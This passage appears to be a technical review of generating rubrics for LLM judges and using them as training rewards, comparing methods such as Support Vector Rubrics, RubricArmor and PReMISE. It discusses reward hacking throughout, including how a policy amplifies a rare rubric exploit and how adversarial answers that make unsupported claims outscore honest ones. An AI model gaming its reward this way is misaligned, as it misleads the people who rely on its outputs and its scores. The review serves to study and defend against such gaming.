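Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human-written ones. Auto-Rubric recovered 40% of the human criteria, and 76% of its criteria matched none of them. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh because their matching rule rejects any criterion broader than the human version, and a criterion the annotators left out can still be sensible. *GenRubric* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how generated and expert-written rubrics rank the same eight responses.

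### How Support Vector Rubrics works

Sun, Li and colleagues set out to close the gap without human-written rubrics. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), keeps a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria and selects six for each prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, writes the criteria and is the default judge. Training runs for three rounds:

1. The model reads preference pairs with their labels and proposes criteria that the preferred response meets better than the other one. The method merges near-duplicates and adds the rest to the bank.
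2. The judge compares the two responses on individual criteria. For each criterion, it gives both responses a pass or a fail and says which is better.
3. A small neural network, the selector, learns which criteria suit a prompt from the words in it. Each criterion also gets one weight that applies to all prompts.
4. The method drops criteria that have little weight, are rarely relevant and help with few difficult pairs.
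5. It then finds the "support pairs", which the current criteria and weights get wrong or only narrowly right. For each one, the model writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. These harder pairs join the training data and supply new criteria for the next round.

The name refers to support vector machines, classifiers whose decision boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it. For prompt x and responses a and b, the margin is

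F(x, a, b) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ(x, a, b)

Here αᵢ(x) is the selector's value for criterion i, wᵢ is the criterion's global weight, and zᵢ is the judge's comparison. The pass or fail marks contribute −1, 0 or +1 to zᵢ, and the choice of the better response adds or subtracts 0.25. A positive margin F means response a wins. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss with F in place of the score gap, log(1 + e^(−F)), plus a penalty for selecting similar criteria together.

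Suppose that a user asks for five tips and the selector picks three criteria:

| Criterion | α × w | Judge's comparison | z | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the requested number of items | 1.0 | Only a passes | +1.25 | +1.250 |
| Has a friendly tone | 0.3 | Both pass, b is better | −0.25 | −0.075 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | 0.1 | Only b passes | −1.25 | −0.125 |

The margin is +1.05, so a wins. With equal weights, the z values sum to −0.25, so b wins. SVR learns this trade-off from the labels.

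### Results on RubricBench

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% and human-written rubrics scored 83.1%. Giving the six selected criteria equal weights lowered SVR's score to 64.3%. Accuracy was 73.5% when the model proposed general qualities of good responses instead of differences within a pair, and 77.6% without the focus on support pairs.

The bank also worked with judges that had no part in training:

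| Judge | SVR (%) | No rubric (%) | Self-generated rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.8 | 55.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.4 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3 | 56.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 55.3 | 53.9 |

SVR and the human-written rubrics reach similar accuracy but make mostly different errors. Each was right on about 150 pairs that the other got wrong, and both were wrong on only 42, compared with about 33 if their errors were unrelated. Criteria that lead to quite different verdicts from the human ones can therefore be about as accurate, which is another reason not to treat the human-written rubric as the only correct one.

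A single criterion per prompt gives 81.5% accuracy, so the other five add little. Sun, Li and colleagues explain that one point often decides a close comparison. Nearly half of the benchmark consists of science and coding pairs, but criteria specific to science or code account for only 34 of about 45,700 recorded selections. SVR still raises the judge's accuracy on the science and coding pairs from about 60% to 83%, so general criteria must be responsible for nearly all of the gain. It is hard to see how general criteria help a judge find the better program or proof so much more often.

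The way the pairs were selected may explain some of the gain. Many rejected answers are longer or more elaborate than necessary, so a criterion about keeping to the request could identify the preferred answer without any check of the content. In one published example, SVR correctly chooses a short email because its criteria penalise unrequested additions. Measuring how often the shorter response is preferred on RubricBench would show how much of the gain this could explain.

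The effect of equal weights is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which says that the selector usually gives only a few of the six criteria a learned weight and that the others are fillers with a weight of 1. Changing the learned weights to 1 should therefore lower the score by 18.5 points only if they are much larger than 1. An independent replication would be valuable, especially for the single-criterion result.

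### More data, but little gain on general benchmarks

SVR isn't suited to someone with only a few dozen comparisons. It used 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, including a small held-out set, about 520 times as many as Auto-Rubric's 70. The selector alone has over a million weights. Sun, Li and colleagues don't report how accuracy changes with fewer pairs, so the minimum SVR needs is unknown.

They also tested SVR on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The general average below is the mean of 12 subset scores from these benchmarks.

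| System | RubricBench | General average | Precise Instruction Following | Safety (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, no rubric | 55.2 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, self-generated rubric | 59.0 | 78.5 | 70.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, SVR | 82.8 | 87.2 | 81.9 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 90.3 | 64.1 | 96.7 |

SVR removes 62% of the judge's errors on RubricBench but less than 2% on the general benchmarks. Sun, Li and colleagues attribute the small general gain to limited headroom, but that can't fully explain it, because a judge with 87% accuracy still has 13 points to gain. The average also combines a 14-point gain on Precise Instruction Following with an 11-point loss on Safety. Even a large sample of preferences can leave out an important subject. HelpSteer3 has few pairs about refusals, and only 33 of the bank's 1,024 criteria concern safety.

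Skywork's scalar model, by contrast, leads on the general average but does no better on RubricBench than GPT-5.4 without a rubric, which scored 61.1%. Evidently, a reward model trained on millions of pairs can still fail on pairs like those in RubricBench.

### Does the shared data source matter?

RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, which SVR was also trained on. Sun, Li and colleagues removed the 4.9% of training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with any of their benchmarks. This should stop SVR from memorising test pairs, but the remaining training pairs still come from the same annotation project. SVR could have learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to prefer, whereas the people who wrote the rubrics had to work from the prompt.

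The published results suggest that this advantage is small. SVR got seven fewer pairs right than the human-written rubrics in the three RubricBench categories that share their names with parts of HelpSteer3 (general, code and STEM), but four more right in all the other categories combined. If the shared source gave SVR a strong advantage, it should have done better in those three categories than in the rest. Category names only roughly indicate where each pair came from, so a breakdown by source would be better evidence.

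Both datasets also reward similar kinds of answers to similar prompts. The bank transfers well from one judge to another, but it may not work for a hospital or law firm whose preferences differ from those in HelpSteer3.

### When a rubric makes the judge worse

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write criteria and then apply them. They found that simple self-generated rubrics like these can do considerable harm (*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*).

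| GPT-4o as judge | JudgeBench (%) | PPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Rubric written from the prompt and eight sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Refined rubric | 73.3 | 73.7 |

With rubrics written from the prompt alone, Llama-3.1-405B lost 16 points on JudgeBench and 10 on PPE. Kawabata and Sugawara likewise found that poor rubrics mislead judges that would otherwise be right.

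Part of the loss may come from how the judge applies the rubric. The judge marks each response separately on yes-or-no criteria and prefers the one with the higher total. The two responses in a JudgeBench pair look alike, so both may pass every general criterion and tie. If ties count as errors, accuracy falls even when no criterion favours the wrong answer.

The refined rubric takes several more steps, none of which requires preference labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four sample responses. The rubric writer splits any criterion that more than two of the eight responses satisfy, because such a criterion is too broad to separate good answers. The method discards criteria that duplicate others or favour a response by the weak Llama-3-8B over one by GPT-4o. It then sets weights that reduce the influence of criteria whose marks tend to agree.

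Shen and colleagues justify the weights with a bound on the probability of a wrong verdict:

P(error) ≤ exp(−½ × (w · μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

The vector μ measures how well each criterion predicts the right answer, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the criteria's errors. If m equally good criteria have equal weights and their errors correlate at ρ, together they predict only as well as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria. With ρ = 0.3, 20 criteria predict about as well as three independent ones, which is one reason long generated rubrics add so little.

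On JudgeBench, much of the gain seems to come from Gemini's sample responses. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, the refined rubric scored 62.3% instead of 73.3%. Gemini's samples can give GPT-4o solutions that it couldn't find itself. CDRRM's rubric for a geometry problem raised the same issue because it contained the answer.

The method did much worse on RubricBench. Sun, Li and colleagues reproduced it without the original code and measured 57.6%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary self-generated rubrics. Preparing the rubrics took more than 273,000 judgements of sample responses.

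### Specialist subjects

A rubric that suits everyday conversation may not work in a specialist field. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B write criteria for several tasks, then had other models apply them. On casual dialogue, the models mostly ranked responses similarly under the same rubric, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 on qualities such as coherence. On summaries of biomedical research, most correlations were below 0.3, and some criteria for accuracy and terminology had correlations near or below zero.

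Human-written criteria didn't solve this problem. When the models applied them to the biomedical summaries, their scores correlated with human scores at −0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 on dialogue. The models probably lacked the knowledge to check the summaries. Better criteria can therefore help when a judge checks the wrong thing, which is a common mistake on RubricBench, but not when it checks the right thing and gets it wrong. The models in this study date from 2024, and current ones may know enough to do better.

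Siro and colleagues also conclude that models apply their own criteria more reliably than human-written ones, but their figures don't support this. They compared scores given with and without examples in the prompt. Agreement between the two sets of scores, averaged over five models and four datasets, was 69% for the models' own criteria and 71% for human-written ones.

Examples from the same field can help a model write better criteria. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. They had Qwen3-14B write new rubrics and measured how closely the resulting scores followed those from the physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation was 0.43 when the prompt contained only the conversation, 0.47 when it also included rubrics for 20 random conversations, and 0.55 when it instead included rubrics for 20 similar ones.

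One of the conversations is with a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. Given only the conversation, the model wrote sensible but general criteria, such as recommending urgent transfer. The physicians also specified what to do about heavy bleeding or a prolapsed umbilical cord while waiting. When the model was shown similar examples written by physicians, its rubric became more practical but also more repetitive. It rewarded advice to transfer the patient and separately penalised leaving that advice out, so it counted the same point twice. Writing each example also takes a physician far more work than choosing between two answers.

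### Can the wording of a criterion decide the verdict?

A judge's marks might depend on how a criterion is phrased as well as on whether the response meets it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's pass or fail marks from the text of the criterion alone. The classifier did better than chance on both medical conversations and research questions.

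Much of this may be harmless. A criterion that asks for the exact starting dose of a drug is harder to meet than one that asks for a polite tone, so more responses will predictably fail it. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests in which a reliable judge should change its mark. In the first, another model wrote one response to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. The judge's marks differed in the expected direction for only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, the model reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the response unchanged. The mark changed in 16.8% of cases for responses by one model and 32.2% for responses by another.

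These are poor results, but the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and Mistral-7B wrote the altered responses and criteria. Some of its texts may not have been altered as intended, although Bagaria and colleagues checked them by hand. The experiment shows a risk for small judges, which many methods that need little data use, but it is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

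When the judge compares two responses and a criterion's wording leads it to pass or fail both, that criterion favours neither, and the other criteria decide the comparison. SVR reduces ties by making the judge name the better response on every criterion, even when both pass. When Sun, Li and colleagues had the judge score each response separately instead, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 79.7%.

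## Training a language model on rubric-based rewards

RubricBench and RewardBench 2 test judges on responses collected in advance. Training is a harder test because the language model being trained, called the policy, keeps changing its responses to earn more reward. If a kind of bad response scores well, the policy tends to find and repeat it, which researchers call reward hacking. PreferenceHack has pairs for a few known biases, such as length, but a policy can also exploit faults that benchmark designers didn't anticipate.

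### How a rare fault becomes a common one

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward to stop the policy from changing too much. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the starting policy. Under the optimal policy, each response's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a gap in the rubric and scores 0.9, while the rest score 0.4. At the theoretical optimum with β = 0.05, the odds of the exploit rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and its share of responses goes from 0.1% to 96%. In a benchmark of pairs drawn from the starting policy, the exploit would appear in about one pair in 500, so it could lower the judge's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Best-of-16 sampling would find it for only 1.6% of prompts. Real training runs move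 towards the optimum without reaching it, so the harm from a fault depends on how strongly training optimises the policy as well as how often the judge is wrong.

### Labels from the 70-pair rubric

Xie and colleagues used a judge with their HelpSteer3 rubric to label pairs of responses to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these labels with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks, with and without a correction for style or length.

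| Source of DPO labels | Arena-Hard (%) | With style control (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | With length control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Learned rubric | 54.2 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 42.2 |

The model trained with the Skywork labels had slightly higher raw scores, but with style control the model trained with the rubric led by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues conclude that training with Skywork's labels led the model to write long answers, whereas training with the rubric improved their quality.

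The table doesn't support this explanation. The starting model lost 8.5 points under style control and the Skywork-trained model lost only 4.8, so training on Skywork's labels can't have caused the drop. Xie and colleagues measured only the last row themselves and took the others from Viswanathan and colleagues (2025). That paper appeared in the same month as Skywork-Reward-V2, so the Skywork model was probably an earlier version. All the Qwen models in the results taken from that paper lost points under style control, and only the one that Xie and colleagues evaluated gained points.

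Another measurement suggests that the evaluation set-up caused this difference. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same starting model on Arena-Hard and got 50.8% without style control and 53.5% with it. Their raw score almost matches the borrowed one, but style control raised their score by 2.7 points, whereas it lowered the borrowed score by 8.5. The rubric-trained model's 2.8-point rise is therefore about what the starting model shows in some set-ups without rubric training. Against Yang and colleagues' starting scores, the rubric-trained model is 3.4 points ahead without style control and 3.5 points ahead with it. That would be a real improvement, but it would not indicate special resistance to style.

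The 0.7-point lead on AlpacaEval with length control is even weaker evidence. The same starting model scored 36.2% in one set of measurements and 28.9% in the other, so the choice of set-up can change a score by about ten times the gap between the rubric and Skywork. Running both trained models through the same evaluation would show which one scores higher. A third model, trained on labels from the same judge without its rubric, would show how much the rubric added.

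With DPO, the judge also labels a fixed set of pairs once and doesn't score new responses as the policy changes. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the rubric's labels are useful for training, but it hardly tests whether a policy could learn to exploit flaws in the rubric.

### Image generation with about 100 pairs

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* tests a stronger form of optimisation, in which the judge scores new outputs throughout training. The method learned its rubrics from as few as 100 preference pairs. It generated five candidate rubrics for each pair, and about 87% of them passed verification at the first attempt. The final fixed rubric has headings such as lighting, anatomy and legible text.

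In each training step, the image generator produces two images for a prompt and the judge uses the rubric to pick the better one. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −0.1. The table shows results for the generator FLUX.1-dev, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. GenEval checks for the right objects and attributes, DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts, and TIIF measures how well the image follows instructions.

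| Training reward | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.66 | 83.84 | 71.09 |
| Judge without a rubric | 0.77 | 85.02 | 75.69 |
| Judge with the learned rubric | 0.80 | 85.76 | 76.85 |

Most of the improvement came from the judge, with the rubric accounting for about a fifth of the gain on GenEval and TIIF and two fifths on DPG-Bench. The rubric's share was larger for a second generator, BAGEL, whose GenEval score rose from 0.82 to 0.87 without the rubric and to 0.92 with it.

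The paper describes the method's risk of reward hacking as low and that of several trained image reward models as high, but it doesn't measure hacking, and none of its runs get their reward from a trained reward model. It argues that the method's risk is low partly because the judge's weights stay frozen, but standard RLHF also freezes the reward model, and policies still learn to exploit its errors.

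This reward is also sensitive to the order of the images. With the rubric, Gemini agreed with human preferences on 92.2% of test pairs in their original order and on 64.4% when the images were swapped, so the order changed the verdict on at least 27.8% of pairs. Training uses one call to the judge per comparison, so some rewards depend on which image comes first. This adds noise to the reward, but the policy can't exploit it because it doesn't control the order. Adding human-labelled examples to the instructions for writing the rubric narrowed the gap in agreement between the two orders from 27.8 to 8.9 points.

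### Rewards without preference labels

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) replaces preference labels with an assumption that a strong model usually answers better than a weak one. For each prompt, the method writes five draft rubrics and applies them to five responses from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B. A criterion's "edge" is the fraction of strong responses that pass it minus the fraction of weak responses that do. The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge and adds criteria for anything that draft missed. Finally, it removes criteria that have an edge below −0.1 or that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy.

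To find missing criteria, the method generates deliberately poor responses whose faults the rubric might not cover. A reviewer without access to the rubric lists those faults, and the method turns them into new criteria. This step increased agreement with expert-written rubrics more than any other step in the first round. The rank correlation between the two sets of rubric scores rose from 0.362 to 0.388, and the full round brought it to 0.408.

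Tkachenko and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, using Rubricon's rubrics as rewards, and tested it on 500 other prompts with the physicians' criteria. In relative terms, the final model scored 20.5% higher than the starting model and 4.5% higher than one trained on rubrics from Shen and colleagues' refinement method. Together with the reported difference of 0.0315 between the two trained models, these percentages imply scores of about 0.61 before training, 0.70 with Shen and colleagues' rubrics and 0.73 with Rubricon's. Training on Shen and colleagues' rubrics therefore produced about three quarters of the gain that training on Rubricon's did.

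This is a better test of reward hacking than most, because a policy that had merely learned to exploit the generated rubrics would probably have done badly on the physicians' criteria. Rubricon's lead also persisted when two other models rescored the answers. However, for HealthBench, the rubric writer's input included an example answer written by a human expert, which may contain more information than a preference label. Tkachenko and colleagues also didn't train a policy on a conventional reward model for comparison.

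### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether model-written rubrics favour dishonest answers when the honest answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Each task has a few documents and a question that they can't answer. One model writes a rubric from the task, a second reads the rubric and writes an answer to maximise its score (the attack), and a third scores both the attack and an honest answer. A fourth checks the attack against a list of claims that the documents do or don't support. The rubric fails if the attack makes unsupported claims and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

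In one task, the user demands a single, unhedged figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents report no trials of prevention. One rubric criterion gave full credit for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that the absence of trials made this the correct figure. An attack that stated 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, explaining that no probability could be derived, scored 36.

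Across 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. The true rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on which model does the final check. When Qin and colleagues changed only this model and kept the rubrics, attacks and scores fixed for 45 tasks, the failure rate was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on the checker. These rates are much higher than those for the full set because the 45 tasks were selected from the hardest.

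When an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence was added, the failure rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was unlikely to be due to chance. Rubrics based on the list of supported claims never failed. This was almost guaranteed because the checker uses the same list, but it shows that a rubric can handle these tasks when its writer recognises the trap.

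Nobody has tested the 70-pair rubric this way. Its revised version has the judge prefer answers that admit missing information over those that invent details, and enforce the user's explicit constraints exactly. The first instruction should help in the ivermectin case, but it conflicts with the second because this user forbids hedging, so the judge would have to decide which matters more.

The attacker in these tests can read the rubric but makes only one attempt, whereas a policy in training can make many thousands but normally sees only its rewards. The failure rates therefore show that the gaps exist, but not how often a trained policy would exploit them.

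### Similar accuracy, very different resistance to attack

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurate reusable rubrics are and how easily an attacker can fool a judge that applies them. It treats the rubric and judge together as one measuring instrument, and checks whether the criteria are well formed, repeated measurements agree, the scores match human preferences, and the rubric resists attack.

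To test the last property, a model writes responses intended to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. An attack succeeds if the judge gives the response at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model, which can't see the score, confirms the violation. Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six sources, including Auto-Rubric, Inverse Constitutional AI and their own method. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when different judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

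| Rubric | Accuracy on preference pairs (%) | Successful attacks (%) | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 68.7 | 29.7 | 0.32 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 67.5 | 51.7 | 0.56 |
| PReMISE, before repair | 65.0 | 46.4 | 0.53 |
| PReMISE, repaired with a limit on lost agreement | 64.9 | 36.0 | 0.52 |
| PReMISE, repaired without the limit | 64.8 | 29.9 | 0.49 |

Auto-Rubric and Inverse Constitutional AI differ by 1.2 points in accuracy but by 22 points in the rate of successful attacks. Repairing the PReMISE rubric likewise made it much harder to fool but barely changed its accuracy. A developer who chose a rubric by its accuracy on fixed pairs would have missed both differences in robustness.

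Auto-Rubric had the lowest attack rate of the six sources before repair. This is encouraging for the method, but the audited rubrics differ from the 70-pair rubric, which has five broad headings. Roy and colleagues gave Auto-Rubric 1,000 pairs from each of four datasets and got 20 criteria per dataset. On UltraFeedback, the average criterion applied to only 3% of prompts. Such narrow criteria may be hard to attack because they seldom give any response a high score, and a policy would learn little from them for the same reason. The broad headings of the 70-pair rubric apply far more often and could be easier to exploit.

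The attack rates may also be too high, because human annotators confirmed 72.7% of a sample of violations that the checking model had flagged. A more skilful attacker could achieve higher rates, however. Roy and colleagues left training a policy on these rubrics to future work.

### Attacking and repairing a rubric before training

Yang and colleagues trained policies on repaired rubrics. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model writes for one prompt. An attacker then writes a response that passes every criterion but has a serious fault. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric to catch it. The method keeps the revision only if the attacker's response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other criteria still work. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

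In one example, the user asks about the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a check on the location.

| Version | Average accuracy on nine test sets (%) |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the prompt | 70.1 |
| Model describes possible faults but writes no attack | 71.7 |
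| Model writes a response without aiming for a fault | 72.8 |
| Full method | 77.1 |

Yang and colleagues found that the number of criteria hardly changed. On JudgeBench, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66, while accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6%. Some of this gain may have come from the rubric writer solving the problem and putting the answer in the rubric, since the method requires each criterion to state the facts or values needed to check it. CDRRM's rubrics sometimes contained the answer too. With GLM-5.1, a stronger rubric writer, accuracy on JudgeBench rose only from 85.4% to 86.3%.

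Yang and colleagues wrote rubrics for 2,000 WildChat prompts and trained three policies with GRPO, using the share of criteria passed as the reward. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across the three policies. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including a run with Chasing the Tail, which refines rubrics by comparing strong responses.

| Rubrics used for training | AlpacaEval (%) | With length control (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | With style control (%) |
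|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Written directly | 32.9 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| Chasing the Tail | 40.0 | 31.9 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

The length-controlled scores suggest that all these rubrics rewarded longer answers to some extent. Training on Chasing the Tail's rubrics raised the raw AlpacaEval score by 12.3 points but the length-controlled score by only 3.0. With RubricArmor, the gains were 11.9 and 4.7 points. Repair seems to have helped the policy improve in ways other than length, but most of the raw gain disappears once length is controlled for. This is indirect evidence about hacking, because a longer answer can be better, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the trained policies exploited the rubrics.

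### Are readable criteria easier to repair?

A written rubric is easy to edit once someone knows what is wrong with it. For example, a check on the location of Paris can be added in one sentence. The repairs by Roy and Yang and their colleagues show that such edits can work without making the rubric much longer.

Finding the faults takes far more work than fixing them. Roy and colleagues made 500 attacks on each criterion, or about 10,000 for a rubric with 20 criteria. A team starting with 70 preference pairs would therefore need many attacks too, although language models can write them. After the more cautious repair, 36% of attacks still succeeded, and a policy trained on the repaired rubric could find new gaps.

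A rubric edit that looks sensible may also do little to improve the trained model. In *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a policy diagnosed its own failures and revised the rubric that guided its training. Compared with the same amount of extra training on the old rubric, the revision had mixed effects, even though some of the feedback came from items in the final test, which should have favoured the revised rubric. The result only partly applies to rubric-based rewards, because the method puts the rubric in the prompt during DPO and doesn't use it to supply the reward.

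A short list, on the other hand, may omit qualities that matter. If the reward is the share of criteria passed, as in RubricArmor, the policy loses no reward by sacrificing a quality that the list omits. The risk is smaller if a judge compares whole responses with the rubric as guidance, as in Auto-Rubric, because the judge can still penalize errors that the rubric doesn't mention, such as placing Paris in Asia.

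That format still lets the judge's own biases affect its verdicts, though. Even with the 70-pair rubric, Qwen3-32B did only about as well as guessing on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, where style often misled it. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts could still get higher rewards by adding length and formatting, even though the rubric calls for concision. Reading the rubric would not reveal this fault, because it lies in how the judge applies the rubric.

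### The missing comparison

None of the studies cited here optimizes the same policy equally strongly against a rubric learned from a few pairs and against a heavily trained reward model. The DPO experiment by Xie and colleagues comes closest in its choice of rewards, but it combines results from different evaluations and optimizes the policy only lightly. Thonet and colleagues compared two rewards in the same training procedure, but both came from the same few dozen choices by each simulated user, so neither was heavily trained.

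A fair test could train the same policy on the same prompts, with the same algorithm, against each of three rewards: Qwen3-8B as a judge without a rubric, the same judge with the 70-pair rubric, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Researchers would save the policy at several KL divergences from its starting point, and people who saw neither the rubric nor the reward would rate its responses. If the reward kept rising while the human ratings fell, the policy would be exploiting the reward. The KL divergence at which this began would show how far the policy could be optimised against each reward before its responses got worse.
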